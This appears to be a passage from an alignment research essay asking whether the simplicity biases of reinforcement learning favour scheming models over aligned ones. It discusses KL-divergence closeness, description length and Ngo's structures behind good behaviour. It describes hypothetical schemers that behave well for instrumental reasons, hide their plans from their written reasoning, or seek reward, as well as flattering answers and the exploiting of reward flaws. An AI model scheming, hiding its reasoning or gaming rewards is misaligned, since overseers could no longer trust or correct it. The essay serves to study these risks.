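Even if we knew how to combine these measures, they would apply most naturally to training that selects among complete programs. Reinforcement learning for language models instead starts from a network that already behaves in particular ways. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the original model. The paper measured closeness by KL divergence, which is small when two models give similar probabilities to the same outputs.

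Suppose a pretrained model gives honest answers 30% of the time, flattering ones 10% and useless ones 60%, and that honest and flattering answers earn the same reward. The closest model that always earns the reward drops the useless answers and keeps the others in proportion, so it is honest 75% of the time and flattering 25%. A model that was always honest would be −log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.7 bits from the original, and one that always flattered would be −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits away. These distances have the same form as Hebbar's formula, but they depend on how often the model already produces a behavior, not on how often its internal program uses a concept.

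KL divergence can't separate two goals that lead to identical outputs. But if the model reasons in writing, its reasoning is part of the output. A pretrained model rarely writes about a secret long-term goal while fixing code, so a schemer that wrote out its plans would be further from the pretrained model than one that inferred them silently. Training may also disfavor reasoning that is hard for the model. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves, for an idealized model of written reasoning, that several common reinforcement learning methods favor "easy-to-reason" chains and can fail on problems that only harder chains solve.

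Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes limited changes. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with linear approximations, which assume that each change to a weight has a constant effect. The divergence from the approximation was 0.042 for one model trained by reinforcement learning and 17.9 for a model trained on worked examples from the same starting point, though with different data. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that the success of reinforcement learning depends closely on what the model has already learned. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned several solution strategies in pretraining, then converged on the most accurate one during reinforcement learning. So similarity to the original model may decide between strategies that earn equal reward, but a difference in reward can override it.

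*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much description such a change requires. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, which a fixed procedure spread across the weights of a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school-level math problems from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. They explain that a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, while a worked solution also contains many details that don't matter for the task.

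The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so 208 bits are enough to describe the improvement, given the pretrained model and the fixed procedure. This is an upper limit for a skill rather than a goal, and it is too coarse to detect a 20-bit difference between two goals. But researchers could use the same method to look for the smallest change that makes a model pursue each of several goals. That would give the goals' description lengths relative to a real transformer, without the need to write them in RASP.

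### One behavior, several structures

Experimenters would still have to establish which goal they had produced, and they have no agreed list of correct outputs to check a goal against. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that motivations that lead to the same behavior in training can lead to very different behavior in deployment. It adds that motivations could change during deployment through reflection or through ideas passed between copies of a model. A simplicity prior over the results of training wouldn't describe those changes.

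The researcher Richard Ngo has described several internal structures that could lie behind one pattern of good behavior:

1. A misaligned goal leads the model to conclude that it should get high reward, and this conclusion produces the behavior.
2. The misaligned goal leads it to conclude that it should behave as an aligned model would.
3. The goal produces both drives, and the model's later behavior depends on how it reconciles them.

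If training steadily removes unnecessary parts, then in the first case it could remove the original goal and leave a model that pursues reward for its own sake. In the second, the same change would leave an aligned model, and in the third it could leave either. The same pressure toward simplicity could therefore produce different goals, depending on which intermediate conclusion the network had stored.

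One objection is that the network may not store an intermediate conclusion. A planner whose goal is to make paperclips can work out each time that high reward would help, so a separate goal of getting reward would make its program longer. The reply in that discussion was that repeating the inference over a million episodes carries a penalty, and even a small one could add up. But this assumes constant pressure toward simpler programs, which we can't take for granted because one of the small transformers that researchers decompiled into RASP became more complicated with further training.

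### What depends on the choice of measure

Behaving well for instrumental reasons does not make a model simpler on any of the four measures. Working out that good behavior serves a later goal takes extra steps or stored information, or at best adds no complexity. Any simplicity advantage schemers have must therefore come from the content of their goals or from the number of goals that would lead to scheming.

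A lasting difference in reward gives an advantage that keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in simplicity, whichever measure of simplicity we use. Faulty rewards therefore count against the intended goal. But training can strengthen a better-rewarded behavior only after the model has tried it. *The behavioral selection model* notes that many current models probably finish training without exploiting flaws in the reward because they never tried those behaviors.

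Which candidate goals look simplest depends on the measure. The intended goal looks complicated if a program must define human preferences from scratch, but simple if it can refer to a concept from pretraining. Heuristics look simple when measured by serial steps, but complicated when measured by total length.

The number of serial steps per token is the measure most closely tied to the transformer's design, and it favors goals that a model can pursue without much unwritten planning. That could disfavor a schemer that has to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, but it would equally disfavor an aligned model that had to solve a hard problem without writing anything down.
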